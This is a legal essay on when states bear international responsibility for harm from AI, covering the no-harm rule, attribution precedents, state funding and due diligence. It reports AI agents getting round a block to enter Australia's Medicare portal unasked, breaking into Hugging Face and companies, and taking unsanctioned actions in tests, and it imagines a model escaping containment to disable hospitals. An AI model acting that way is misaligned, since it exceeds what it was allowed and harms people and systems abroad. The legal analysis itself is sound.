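Suppose someone uses an AI model to engineer a pathogen and then releases it. The deaths would easily count as significant harm, and the virus would spread by the laws of nature. But the release would be deliberate, and by the logic of the Commission's weapons store example, a deliberate attack is not a physical consequence of the activity that supplied the means. Here the model would have supplied only some of the means. The 2001 articles better fit an accident, such as the escape of an AI-designed virus from a laboratory, but then the obvious state to blame would be the one where the laboratory stood.

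*Corfu Channel* and the *Alabama* award offer a better basis for a claim over deliberate misuse, since Britain had to pay under the *Alabama* award for attacks that Confederate sailors carried out. If an attacker used an AI model to start an epidemic, a country that suffered from it could argue that the host state, like Britain, let a dangerous instrument leave its jurisdiction after clear warnings. That country would have to show what the warnings were and that the model had made a real difference to the attacker.

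The cyber debate has prepared lawyers best for the case of a disabled power grid. A nationwide blackout would stop ventilators and water pumps and spoil food, clearly harming people and property, and the harm would be serious enough for Rule 6 of the Tallinn Manual. The claim might still fail on the narrow reading of the 2001 articles, because the damage came from commands sent over a network. But that reading is least convincing here, since a malicious command can wreck a transformer just as an explosion can. Coco and Dias think that even a slight chance of error requires the utmost care where AI controls power systems, particularly in nuclear facilities.

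In one respect, an AI system beyond human control fits the 2001 articles better than deliberate misuse does. The danger lies in the system itself, as it does in a store of unstable explosives, and no terrorist or foreign government comes between the activity and the harm. Lawyers for the host state would answer that an AI agent, unlike explosives, chooses among possible actions, and that the Commission was not thinking of machines that make plans. Both points are fair, and the articles were finished two decades before anyone had to consider the question.

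The Commission did intend to cover what it called ultra-hazardous activities, where disaster is unlikely but would be grave. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) wants courts to place advanced AI in a similar category from American law, under which a company that blasts with dynamite must pay for the damage however careful it was. Under the international rules, a state whose activities are ultra-hazardous still owes only due diligence.

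More than one state could also have authority over the same AI system. In the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, the models behind them kept running on OpenAI's own computers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026). There was still a machine to switch off, and only one state had authority over it. But a system that copied itself to servers in several countries would be subject to several governments. The Commission says that when more than one state has jurisdiction over an activity, each must comply with the duty, and where appropriate they must do so together.

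Purely economic loss is the weakest basis for a claim. If foreign AI products put a country's call centres out of business, its losses could be enormous, but they would come from competition, and hardly any state accepts a duty to protect other countries from that. The Commission deliberately excluded harm from economic policy, and the Trail Smelter tribunal had already refused to compensate lost trade. An AI agent that disabled a country's banks would be different, because the claimant could point to damaged systems as well as lost money. If an economic collapse were bad enough to cause hunger, the claim would no longer be purely economic.

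### An uninvited visit to Medicare

An incident in Australia tests the rule on a much smaller scale. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on healthcare got round a block and entered the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*. The agent also gained access to three other government systems. Nobody had told it to break in. OpenAI said its models had been looking up answers to questions about Australia during an internal evaluation.

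OpenAI discovered the entry around 11 August, while reviewing its agents' behaviour after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September it sent an email to a largely unmonitored public inbox. Information Age reported that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, heard about the entry only on 15 September. That was almost three months after it happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable".

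The damage appears to have been small. The portal is separate from the systems that hold individual patients' claims. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but the government did not believe the agent had reached any personal information. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, described the break-in as "a very serious incident" with a "relatively minor" impact, according to The Irish Times.

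That impact probably falls below the threshold of the no-harm rule. The Commission requires a real detrimental effect on something like health, property or industry, measurable by objective standards. Australia had to spend money investigating and securing its systems, but it would struggle to show much more harm than that. A claim under *Corfu Channel* has the further weakness that the United States government can hardly have known about the entry in June, since OpenAI itself did not know about it until August.

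The argument that Washington should have known grows stronger with each new case. *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Scarcella and Merken, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic's models had hacked three companies and that a Meta model had breached another during security testing. OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German website that spring. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, they took unsanctioned actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that the company's agents had been involved in at least 80 other incidents (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*). Many of these alleged incidents may have been trivial or confined to the United States.

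But the duty of prevention begins with a risk, so Australia could concede that the Medicare incident caused no significant harm and still cite it as evidence that testing such agents with internet access risks something worse. This is a better argument than claiming that a list of file names amounts to significant harm.

Australia's more natural complaint is that someone entered its government's computers without permission, whatever damage followed. Many states hold that international law protects their *sovereignty*, meaning their authority over their own territory, against such intrusions by other states. In *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem discusses this rule in light of the Australian case and other incidents. Drawing on the Tallinn Manual, she writes that a state can violate another's sovereignty by infringing its territorial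 integrity, or by interfering with or usurping its government's functions. She also asks whether the rule requires intent, a question that arises when an AI agent has done something nobody wanted.

States disagree about how much the sovereignty rule forbids. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, describes three camps:

- France and the African Union treat any unauthorised access by a state as a violation, even if it has no harmful effect.
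- Most Western governments, like the Tallinn Manual, require physical damage, a loss of function or interference with inherently governmental functions.
- The United Kingdom does not accept that such a rule yet exists for cyber operations, and the United States has avoided committing itself.

Entering the Medicare portal violates sovereignty on the French view, but probably not on the view of most Western governments, because the portal kept working and reading files did not stop officials from doing their jobs. Australia would also have to accuse a state that has never clearly accepted the rule.

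All three camps share a more basic problem. They disagree about what one state may do to another, but OpenAI is a private company. Coco and Dias read *Corfu Channel* as requiring a state to restrain private actors as well, which might offer a way round this. But the United Nations norm of 2015 mentions only "internationally wrongful acts", and a company's break-in is not one unless it counts as the act of a state. To accuse the United States of violating its sovereignty directly, Australia would have to show that OpenAI's conduct was legally America's own.

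## When does a private laboratory's conduct count as the state's own?

A government contract does not by itself make a laboratory's conduct the state's own. OpenAI had a Pentagon contract when its agent entered the Medicare portal, but Australia would have to connect the US government to the evaluation the agent was taking part in to attribute the agent's conduct to the United States.

The rules on attribution are in the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility, completed in 2001. The United Nations' *State responsibility*, an index page last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on the Articles. But the International Court of Justice has accepted the main attribution rules as customary law, so their legal status is more settled than that of anything written specifically about AI.

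By default, private conduct is not the state's. The Commission noted that a state could in theory be held responsible for the conduct of everyone living in its territory and every organization incorporated there, but that international law avoids this. Otherwise, states would be responsible for almost everything, and people acting on their own account would be treated as government agents. OpenAI's conduct is therefore not American state conduct merely because OpenAI is an American company.

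### Four routes to attribution

Article 4 covers the organs of the state, such as ministries, armies, courts and town councils. Their conduct counts as the state's even when it is commercial. When a defence ministry signs a contract for an AI model, the signing is an act of the state, but what the supplier does afterwards usually is not.

Under a related rule, Article 7, an organ's official conduct counts as the state's own even if the organ disobeys instructions. The leading case is *Caire*, in which two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman, took him to their barracks when they failed, and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their official status and used means which that status gave them.

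Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private security firm that runs a prison or a railway company with police powers. An arrest by the railway's officers is an act of the state, but a ticket sale is not. The injured country does not need to show that the government controlled the particular decision.

Article 8 matters most for contractors. It applies to a person or group acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the allegedly wrongful conduct.

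Under Article 11, a state can also make private conduct its own afterwards. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect it. Ayatollah Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue, other authorities endorsed the policy, and the International Court of Justice held that the continuing occupation had become an act of the Iranian state. The state has to identify the conduct and accept it as its own, so verbal approval alone is generally not enough.

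### Why paying the contras was not enough

The best-known case on funding and control concerns United States support in the 1980s for the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government. Congress allowed up to $24 million for them in the 1984 financial year. According to the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities (Judgment)* of 1986, American authorities "largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organized" the main contra force. Nicaragua argued that the killings and kidnappings the contras had allegedly committed were therefore acts of the United States.

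The Court first asked whether the contras were so dependent on the United States, and so much under its control, that the law should treat them as an American organ. It found that they had at one time needed American support to carry out their most significant operations, but it found no clear evidence that the United States had used this dependence to control everything they did. The contras also reportedly kept fighting after American military aid ended in 1984.

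Nicaragua pointed out that each contra offensive followed new American funding. The Court accepted that an offensive might have to wait for funds, but not that the United States had therefore planned it. The Court also discussed a congressional committee's view that the only control available was "cessation of aid". It reasoned that the power to cut off aid created a potential for control, but that Nicaragua still had to prove the United States had exercised that control.

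In the second step, the court considered particular operations. Even if the United States played a decisive part in financing the contras, choosing their targets and planning their campaign, this did not show that it had directed the alleged abuses, because the contras could have committed them on their own. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had *effective control* of the operations in which the abuses occurred.

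The International Court of Justice did attribute some other attacks to the United States. People paid or instructed by an American agency had laid mines in Nicaraguan harbours under the supervision of American agents. The Court attributed these attacks to the United States because of the government's link to the particular acts, regardless of the sum of money involved. It added that the United States remained responsible for its own conduct towards Nicaragua, including its support for the contras, regardless of who was responsible for the contras' own acts.

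### Srebrenica and the looser test

Meanwhile another court had adopted a less demanding standard. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had to decide, in the case of Duško Tadić, whether the war in Bosnia was an international conflict. This depended on the relationship between the Yugoslav authorities and the Bosnian Serb army. The chamber did not think such a high degree of control was needed in every case. It considered *overall control* sufficient for an organised military group, meaning that the state helps to plan and supervise the group's military operations in general, as well as paying for them, but need not have ordered each one.

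Bosnia relied on this test in its own case against Serbia. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica. Serbia had financed and armed those forces and paid some of their officers' salaries. Bosnia argued that the genocide was therefore Serbia's own act.

The International Court of Justice disagreed in 2007. It held that being on Belgrade's payroll did not by itself make the officers Serbian organs, and that the Bosnian Serb leadership had kept some real independence. The Court then found no effective control by Belgrade over the massacre itself. *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment* (Cassese, 2007) explains that the Court rejected the overall control test on two grounds. The criminal tribunal's task was to try individuals, so it had no need to rule on state responsibility. The test was also so loose that it would make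 a state answer for conduct too remote from its own.

The first ground is not decisive, because the tribunal had presented its test as part of the general law on attribution. Cassese had been one of the appeal judges in the Tadić case. The real disagreement is over the second ground, and a lawyer could reasonably take either side. But the stricter test is now well established before the International Court of Justice.

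For most AI contracts, the choice between the stricter and looser tests may not matter. The criminal tribunal's looser test required something "going beyond the mere financing and equipping" of the Bosnian Serb forces, so a state that only paid a laboratory would not meet it either. The tribunal was also ruling on an army, so a country could apply its reasoning to a software company only by analogy.

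### A ministry buys a standard service

Suppose a health ministry subscribes to a commercial AI model, and the laboratory that made it later loses control of a more powerful one. Under Article 4, the ministry is a state organ but the laboratory is not. If the ministry's staff used the model to break into a foreign computer system, the break-in would therefore be the state's own act. But subscribing to the model does not make everything the laboratory does an act of the state.

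Article 5 would apply only if the law gave the company some public power, such as deciding visa applications. The company's refusal of a visa could then count as an act of the state. Its work on the next model would still be private business, as a railway's purchase of new carriages would be.

The subscription also does not give the ministry effective control under Article 8. The ministry can cancel, but this gives it only the potential for control that the Court discussed in Nicaragua's case. That potential is weaker here, because the contras depended on American aid far more than a leading laboratory depends on one customer. The Pentagon's worry that Anthropic's model might shut down during an operation suggests that even a large customer does not direct the laboratory.

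After an accident, ministers could make the company's conduct the state's own under Article 11, for instance by declaring that the release of the model had been government policy and would continue. Praising the company or opposing calls to close it would fall far short of this.

### A laboratory builds to a military specification

A specification is closer to an instruction, and whether Article 8 attributes the laboratory's conduct to the state depends on what the specification requires the laboratory to do. Suppose an army commissions an AI agent that can find and exploit flaws in foreign networks. If the laboratory uses the agent against a target the army has chosen, it is acting on the state's instructions, and the attack is an act of the state. If soldiers operate the agent themselves, the attack is an act of the state under Article 4.

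The answer is less clear if the agent escapes during the company's own tests and disables hospitals abroad. The Commission's commentary says that a state giving lawful instructions does not generally take on the risk that a private party will carry them out unlawfully. It suggests asking whether the unlawful conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. The injured country could argue that breaking into the wrong network is incidental to building a tool for breaking into networks. The state could answer that it ordered a working tool and never authorised a test on the open internet. Both arguments are plausible, and no court has considered such a case.

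The injured country would have a stronger case if army officers had run the test. When a state has effective control of an operation, the conduct is attributed to the state even if the people carrying it out ignored a particular instruction. The injured country could also rely on a specification that required the company to remove a safeguard, if removing it caused the harm, because the state would then have ordered the conduct at issue.

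Article 5 adds little, because writing software for an army is not in itself an exercise of public power. The article could apply if the law authorised the company to carry out cyber operations on the state's behalf. Article 11 could apply if a government defended an unauthorised attack as a legitimate military operation and chose to continue it.

The exchange of information under the Pentagon's prototype contracts is evidence of cooperation, but it does not show who directed the work. According to the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, a claimant must establish the link between the conduct and the state with reasonable certainty. A foreign government could find this difficult if the contracts and test records are secret.

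### The state runs or owns the laboratory

A government department that runs a laboratory is a state organ under Article 4, so the state is responsible for the department's official conduct, and no one has to prove that the state controlled the work. Under Article 7, the state remains responsible even if a scientist ignored the safety rules.

An AI agent that disobeyed its operators would raise a newer question, because the articles cover organs, persons and entities, and an AI agent currently has no such legal status. The more natural approach is to treat the agent as equipment and attribute to the state the department's decision to run it. The state would then have little room to disown the agent's actions, but the injured country would still have to prove that running the agent broke an international obligation.

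International law generally treats a company as separate from its shareholders, so a state is not normally responsible for a company's conduct just because it owns most or even all of the company. In *SEDCO*, a state-owned oil company had in effect seized property, but the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran because there was no proof that Iran had used its ownership to direct it. The tribunal did attribute companies' conduct to the state in cases where the state had used its ownership or control to achieve a particular result, or where the company exercised public powers.

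By this reasoning, HUMAIN's decisions do not automatically count as Saudi Arabia's, although a Saudi state fund owns it. Saudi Arabia's link to the conduct of xAI, in which HUMAIN holds a minority stake, is weaker still. But if a government used its majority on a laboratory's board to force the release of a model over the safety team's objections, the release could be an act of the state under Article 8.

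Ordinary procurement will therefore rarely make a laboratory's conduct the state's own. Any of these facts could change the answer:

- The law gives the laboratory a public power, and the harm comes from its use of that power.
- Officials ordered the harmful act, or ordered the laboratory to remove the safeguard that would have prevented it.
- Officials ran the test or deployment in which the harm occurred.
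- The government used its shares or its seats on the board to bring about the particular decision.
- The government later accepted the conduct as its own.

### Can a state hide behind its contractors?

Critics say this strict test gives governments a reason to distance themselves from dangerous work. In his dissent in the Bosnian case, Judge Awn Al-Khasawneh warned that it would allow states to carry out criminal policies through others without incurring direct responsibility. A government could similarly pay a private laboratory to do research it would not want to answer for, and might avoid direct responsibility by supervising the work as little as possible and giving no orders about safety.

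The usual view is that a state still answers for its own failures of care when a private laboratory's conduct does not count as the state's own. *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007) reports that the International Court of Justice found Serbia had not committed the Srebrenica genocide but had breached its duty to prevent it. Coco and Dias apply the same reasoning to AI, arguing that states may be liable for failing to prevent, stop or redress harm from AI, whoever causes it.

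This answers the charge of impunity well, but a state that fails to prevent a disaster does not face the same consequences as one that causes it. The International Court of Justice did not order Serbia to pay compensation for failing to prevent genocide, because Bosnia had not shown that action by Serbia would have averted it. The reply also depends on the state having had a duty to prevent the harm. That duty is easiest to show for the state that hosts the laboratory. A claim against a foreign government that has only invested in the laboratory would have to start from that government's own decision to invest.

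## Can paying for AI development itself breach the duty?

When a ministry signs an AI contract or a treasury buys shares in a laboratory, the payment is the state's own act, so another country can object to it without proving that the laboratory's conduct counts as the state's. The objecting country must still show that the payment broke an obligation, which is harder because international law has no general rule against funding dangerous work.

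The no-harm rule is the most obvious one to apply, and it covers activities under a state's jurisdiction or control. A laboratory is usually under the jurisdiction of its host state alone, so a foreign state that funds it can argue that it controls only its own money. Possible replies come from the law on rebels, fossil fuels, seabed mining and satellites, under which a state can sometimes be responsible for supporting what someone else does.

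### Money for the contras

In 1986, the International Court of Justice refused to treat the contras' killings as American acts, but it held that American support for the contras up to the end of September 1984, including the money, was "a clear breach" of the principle of *non-intervention*. This rule of international law forbids a state to coerce another in matters that each state may decide freely, such as its political system.

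In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice found that arming and training the contras amounted to a threat or use of force against Nicaragua. Merely supplying them with funds was undoubtedly an act of intervention, but not a use of force. A payment can therefore breach the rule against intervention without breaching the rule against force, so a claimant has to be precise about which rule it relies on.

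American officials had said the programme was meant only to stop weapons reaching rebels in El Salvador. The Court thought it "strains belief" that a force formed to oppose the Nicaraguan government wanted only that. It held that a state intervenes if it supports such a force in order to coerce the government, even if the state itself does not aim to overthrow it. A funder therefore cannot rely on its own limited aims when it knows that the recipient's go further.

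The terms of the funding also mattered. From October 1984 Congress allowed only humanitarian assistance, such as food, clothing and medicine. The Court accepted that strictly humanitarian aid is lawful whatever the recipients' politics. But to be lawful, aid labelled humanitarian had to go to everyone in need in Nicaragua, not just to the contras and their dependants.

Little of this applies directly to frontier AI, because the breach depended on coercion. A government that invests in a laboratory for profit, or buys a model for its hospitals, is not trying to force another country to do anything. The rule would apply if a government paid a group to attack a neighbour's power grid with AI agents to force it to change its policies. It does not cover a government that is only reckless about where its money goes. The judgment is still useful because it examined the funding separately, as the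 state's own conduct.

### Fossil fuel subsidies

The climate opinion of 2025 is a closer precedent because it concerns carelessness, which does not require an intent to harm. Some participants had told the International Court of Justice that emitting greenhouse gases is not unlawful in itself, and that the emissions of private companies are not acts of the state. The Court replied that the wrongful act is the state's breach of its duty to protect the climate, not the emission. It said that a state's failure to take appropriate action, including through fossil fuel production, consumption, exploration licences or subsidies, "may constitute an internationally wrongful act".

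Due diligence requires states to regulate private companies. If a state fails to do so, that failure is itself the breach, so there is no need to attribute the companies' conduct to the state.

Readers disagree about how far the opinion restricts subsidies. *Historic International Court of Justice Opinion Confirms States' Climate Obligations*, from the sustainable development think tank IISD, interprets it to mean that granting a fossil fuel subsidy can itself be a breach. E-International Relations (2025) similarly takes it as a signal that expanding coal, oil and gas could be unlawful. A narrower reading relies on the grammar of the sentence, which makes the failure to protect the climate the wrong and a subsidy one way of failing. On that reading, a court would consider the subsidy alongside the government's other actions. A country that subsidised heating oil for poor households while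 quickly cutting its total emissions might not be in breach.

The narrower reading seems safer, because the Court wrote "may" and did not examine any particular subsidy. But under both readings, a payment can form part of a breach, and it is hard to see how a state could meet a duty to restrain an activity by paying for more of it.

The claimant could bring its case before any disaster occurred. In Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), the international lawyer Jutta Brunnée welcomes the Court's clarity on this point, because some of its earlier judgments had seemed to require damage. She also notes that a state cannot excuse itself by pointing to other states and companies that contribute to the risk.

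The Court's reasoning about oil is hard to apply to AI. The Court was applying environmental duties, and the no-harm rule may not extend to every harm that AI could cause. The Court also noted that scientists can determine each state's total contribution to global emissions, but nobody can calculate how much a research grant adds to the chance of an AI catastrophe. Some AI subsidies may even reduce that chance, for instance by paying for better security or independent testing.

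The third difficulty matters most to foreign investors. When the Court discussed private emissions, it referred to companies under the state's own jurisdiction. It did not say whether a state breaches its duty by paying for oil wells in another country. The opinion therefore gives good support to a claim against a host state that subsidises a laboratory it should be supervising, but much less to a claim against a foreign sovereign wealth fund that invests in the laboratory.

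### Sponsoring a mining company

No state owns the deep seabed beyond national limits. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a private company may explore or mine it only with a state's sponsorship. The company's state of nationality must sponsor it, and if another state or its nationals effectively control the company, that state must too.

A chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) set out the duties of states that sponsor seabed mining in its advisory opinion, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). It stressed that sponsorship is a choice, since the treaty does not oblige a state to sponsor anyone. Under the treaty, nationality or control is not enough to ensure that a miner follows the rules, so mining also requires a separate decision by a state to sponsor the miner, and that decision creates duties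 for the state.

The state's main obligation is a "responsibility to ensure" that the miner complies with the treaty and its contract. The chamber interpreted this as a duty of conduct that demands more care over riskier activities. It explained that treaties use "ensure" where it would be unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation by a private company, but also unsatisfactory to let the state say only that private conduct is not its own. A government that funds a private AI laboratory is in much the same position.

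To hold a sponsor liable for damage its miner caused, a claimant has to prove that the sponsor failed in its own duties and that this failure caused the damage. A sponsor that took all necessary and appropriate measures is not liable. The chamber rejected arguments for *strict liability*, which means liability without fault.

The chamber also had to decide which stages of mining a sponsor must supervise. It included lifting the minerals from the seabed and removing water from them at sea, but not processing them on land. A similar rule for AI would have to specify which stages of development it covers. It would presumably include training a frontier model, but it might exclude making chips at a factory that supplies thousands of customers.

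Another passage helps explain why a duty limited to host states might not be enough. The chamber refused to give developing countries lighter general duties as sponsors, partly because companies from rich countries could then set up subsidiaries there to escape stricter rules. It warned against sponsoring states "of convenience". A wealthy government could similarly pay for risky AI research in a country with weak supervision. If only the host owed a duty, the government that had made the research possible would owe none.

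But sponsorship differs from funding, since a sponsoring state need not pay the mining company anything. It gives the company the permission it legally needs to work, and it controls the company through its own laws. A state that owns shares in a foreign AI laboratory has neither power, because the laboratory can operate without its approval and its parliament cannot normally regulate engineers working abroad. The treaty's effective-control condition would fit a state that owned most of a foreign laboratory, but a minority shareholder rarely has that much control.

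### Buying a launch

Space law deals more directly with customers. The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972) applies to every "launching State", defined as a state that launches a space object or "procures" its launching, or one from whose territory or facility the object is launched. A government that has no rockets but pays a foreign company to put its satellite into orbit can therefore be a launching state, along with the country where the rocket took off.

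If the satellite falls on a third country, each launching state is liable for the damage, however careful it was. EPIL's *Outer Space Liability for Damages*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that the earlier Outer Space Treaty uses the same words about procuring a launch. It adds that several states may be responsible for a single private space activity on a broad reading of the treaty. So space law allows a buyer and a host to be responsible at the same time.

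The Convention does not define "procures". The word most naturally covers a state that pays for a launch to take place on its behalf. It would be a strange word for a state that later buys weather pictures from the satellite. Commissioning a laboratory to train a new model is comparable to buying the launch, while subscribing to a finished model is more like buying the pictures. Share purchases are harder to classify. An investor that funds a particular training run comes close to procuring it, but one that buys existing shares from another investor gives the laboratory no new money.

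### No equivalent treaty for AI

The obvious objection is that sponsoring and launching states have these duties because they accepted them in treaties. No treaty requires a state to sponsor a frontier AI laboratory or makes a state liable because it procured a model. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, observes that debates on AI liability remain mainly within national systems, although the harm can cross borders.

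A government could go further and argue that states wrote "procures" into the space treaty because a customer would not otherwise have been liable, so a customer owes nothing where there is no treaty. It could also deny that treaties follow any general principle about funders. The main treaties on nuclear accidents make the operator of the plant liable, not whoever financed it. Tran lists this approach, known as liability channelling, as a possible model for AI.

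The objection is convincing against applying the space liability rule to AI. Liability regardless of care is exceptional, and states accepted it for falling space objects, whose victims can do nothing to protect themselves. A similar case could be made for frontier AI, but it would be an argument for a new treaty.

This argument is less convincing against the seabed opinion. ITLOS took much of its account of due diligence from general international law, including the *Pulp Mills* judgment and the International Law Commission's articles on prevention. The treaty added the link between the sponsor and the miner, so that sponsorship triggers the duty. Without such a treaty, a claimant has to show a link that customary law already recognises. For a host state, that link is jurisdiction. A foreign funder has no jurisdiction over the laboratory, so the claimant would have to show that the funder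 had some form of control, which funding alone does not prove.

### Helping another state to break the law

Under a separate rule, Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state is responsible if it aids or assists another state in committing an internationally wrongful act. The assisting state must know the circumstances of the act, and the act must also be wrongful for the assisting state to commit. The International Court of Justice accepted in 2007 that Article 16 reflects customary law, so the rule does not depend on a treaty.

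The usual examples of a state assisting another's wrong are military. Moynihan (2016), in a Chatham House paper, mentions countries that let the forces invading Iraq in 2003 use their airspace or territory, and others that allegedly helped the United States with secret transfers of terrorism suspects or with drone strikes. Money can also be assistance. According to a summary of the Commission's commentary by the Nuhanovic Foundation, which supports war victims' claims, the help must have contributed significantly but need not have been essential. The helper is then responsible for its own assistance, not for the whole of the other state's wrong.

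The mental element is unsettled. The article's text requires knowledge, but the commentary adds that the assisting state must intend the wrongful act to take place. Hardly any government invests in AI intending another state to break the law. If knowledge is enough, the article covers more, such as a government that keeps paying after it learns of a specific violation. The international lawyers Nolte and Aust think the rules on complicity are not developed enough to give clear answers in all the disputed cases, which involved much more familiar conduct than AI development.

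A more serious problem is that Article 16 covers only help to another state, not to a laboratory. Just Security has published discussions of whether the rule could apply to a state that assists an armed group, since governments often fight alongside local partners. Even if it could, that would be of limited use here, because the rules on armed conflict bind organised armed groups directly, while a company that loses control of an AI agent has usually broken no international obligation, so there is no wrongful act for its funder to have assisted.

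If the host state breached the no-harm rule by refusing to supervise the laboratory, a claimant might argue that a foreign state that funded the laboratory assisted that breach. But the funder helped the laboratory build a model, and did not help the host government neglect its duty. The claim would be more persuasive if the money went to the host government itself. Suppose two governments jointly finance a national laboratory that one of them runs, and the other learns that its partner has cancelled the required safety tests. If it pays its next instalment anyway, it is knowingly helping another state, and Article 16 could well apply.

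### What the UN expects of states as customers

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to public money more broadly but are not binding. Principle 4 recommends that states take additional steps to prevent human rights abuses by companies they own, control or substantially support through state agencies such as export credit agencies. Where appropriate, these steps include requiring the company to examine its own effects on human rights. Principle 6 asks states to promote respect for human rights among the companies they do business with, and its commentary mentions procurement as an opportunity to do so.

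Both principles say what states "should" do, and the document states that it creates no new obligations in international law. The document also concerns human rights, and whether those rights protect people in other countries from AI is a separate question. Still, a government that supports the Principles can hardly claim that it need not care what a company does with government money. The Principles also ask more of a state that owns or supports a company than of one that only buys from it.

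### One laboratory and three governments

Suppose a private laboratory is training a model that can operate computer systems without supervision. The host country's defence ministry has paid for a prototype and receives the test results. A second country's cabinet has ordered its sovereign wealth fund to buy new shares worth 10 per cent of the company, and the laboratory uses the money to train the model. A third country's health ministry pays for access to an older model. In March the tests show the new model breaking out of closed test environments. The laboratory carries on without improving its security. In June the model escapes and shuts down hospital computers in a fourth country, where patients die.

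Assume that the no-harm rule covers harm of this kind, which is plausible but not settled.

The host country would have owed a duty even if it had spent nothing, because the laboratory was under its jurisdiction. If it had no law on containing dangerous models, or did not enforce the one it had, the host country itself failed in that duty. Under the reasoning of the climate opinion, the injured country would not need to attribute the laboratory's conduct to the host country.

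The contract strengthens the case because it gave the host both knowledge and influence. The ministry received the March results, so the government cannot plead ignorance as Albania did over the mines. It could not do so even if the results went to a procurement office and never reached the regulator, because both are organs of the same state. The ministry could also have withheld the next payment until the laboratory repaired its security, and a state that must use all the means at its disposal has to consider its contracts as well as its laws. Cancelling the contract in April would have reduced the host's influence without ending its duty.

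The investing country is the difficult case. Buying the shares was its own act because the cabinet ordered the purchase. If the fund had decided independently, this would be open to dispute. But the investor was not coercing anyone, so the contras judgment does not make the purchase unlawful. The seabed treaty would require effective control of the laboratory, which the country did not have, and Article 16 does not cover assistance to a company. The country could also argue that buying shares has no physical consequences in the sense of the 2001 articles on prevention. Space law offers some support for a claim by analogy, because the money paid for the training itself, but no treaty extends that analogy to AI.

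A better argument comes from Bosnia's case against Serbia. The International Court of Justice held that Serbia had a duty to prevent genocide in Bosnia, largely because its political, military and financial links gave it influence over the people who committed it. An injured country could argue that a state whose investment gives it influence over a dangerous laboratory should likewise use that influence to prevent harm. But Serbia's duty came from the Genocide Convention, and the Court said expressly that it was not setting a general rule for all duties of prevention. A state with a 10 per cent shareholding would also have far less influence than Serbia had.

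Some facts could strengthen the case against the investing country. A board seat with a veto over new training runs would be some evidence of control. The timing of its payments would also matter. If the country bought all its shares in January, it did not know about the test results and had little power to act once they arrived. But if it paid a second instalment in May after reading them, it chose to finance the training knowing the danger, when it could still have set conditions. No court has held that such a payment breaches the no-harm rule, but it would be reasonable to ask one to do so in this case.

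The claim against the country that only buys access is the weakest. Signing the subscription was an act of state, like buying the shares, but the health ministry paid for an existing service, received no test results and had no say in the training. Its fees added to the laboratory's revenue, as every customer's did, but if that were enough, almost every government that uses a commercial AI model would be responsible for the accident. Whether small contributions carry moral responsibility is a separate question. Legally, the country has probably failed, at most, to follow the recommendation in Principle 6.

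The ministry would lose this advantage if it paid in advance for the laboratory to train a new medical model, because it would then be closer to the state that procures a launch. If it ran the model on its own hospital networks and the model damaged systems abroad from there, the activity would be under its own jurisdiction. It would then owe the same duty of prevention as any other host, regardless of who had paid for the model.

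## What precautions must a funding state take?

Due diligence means making a reasonable effort, which courts and the International Law Commission have broken down into steps. A state should assess the harm an activity could do abroad before authorising it, regulate the activity and enforce the rules, monitor it, notify and consult the countries at risk, and prepare for emergencies. If the no-harm rule covers AI, a host state has to take these steps. No court has applied them to a foreign state that only supplies money. For such a state, they can support an argument by analogy or serve as a guide to careful spending.

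### The road along the San Juan

In December 2010 Costa Rica started building a road almost 160 kilometres long near its border with Nicaragua. The road followed the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua, for 108 kilometres. The two countries were already before the International Court of Justice over a small area of wetland where Nicaragua had dug a channel and stationed troops. Costa Rica said it needed the road to reach police posts and remote villages, and to evacuate people if fighting broke out.

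Nicaragua complained that Costa Rica had never assessed what the road would do to the river. Costa Rica replied that it had made a preliminary assessment and found no risk of significant harm, but it produced no evidence of that assessment. The International Court of Justice (2015) therefore made its own judgment of the risk from the project's size, location and surroundings. About half of the riverside stretch lay within 100 metres of the bank, and some of it within five. The road often crossed slopes, and almost a quarter of it ran through former forest, so rain could wash soil into the water. A protected wetland lay on the Nicaraguan side. The Court concluded that Costa Rica should have carried out a full assessment before work began.

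Costa Rica also argued that it didn't need to make an assessment because it had declared a state of emergency in the border area. The Court held that national law can determine what an assessment contains, but not whether a state must make one. It left open whether a real emergency might be an excuse under international law, because Costa Rica had not shown that there was one. The project was going to take years, and the decree came two months after work had started. Costa Rica also relied on studies from 2012 to 2015, but these measured the damage from stretches of road it had already built.

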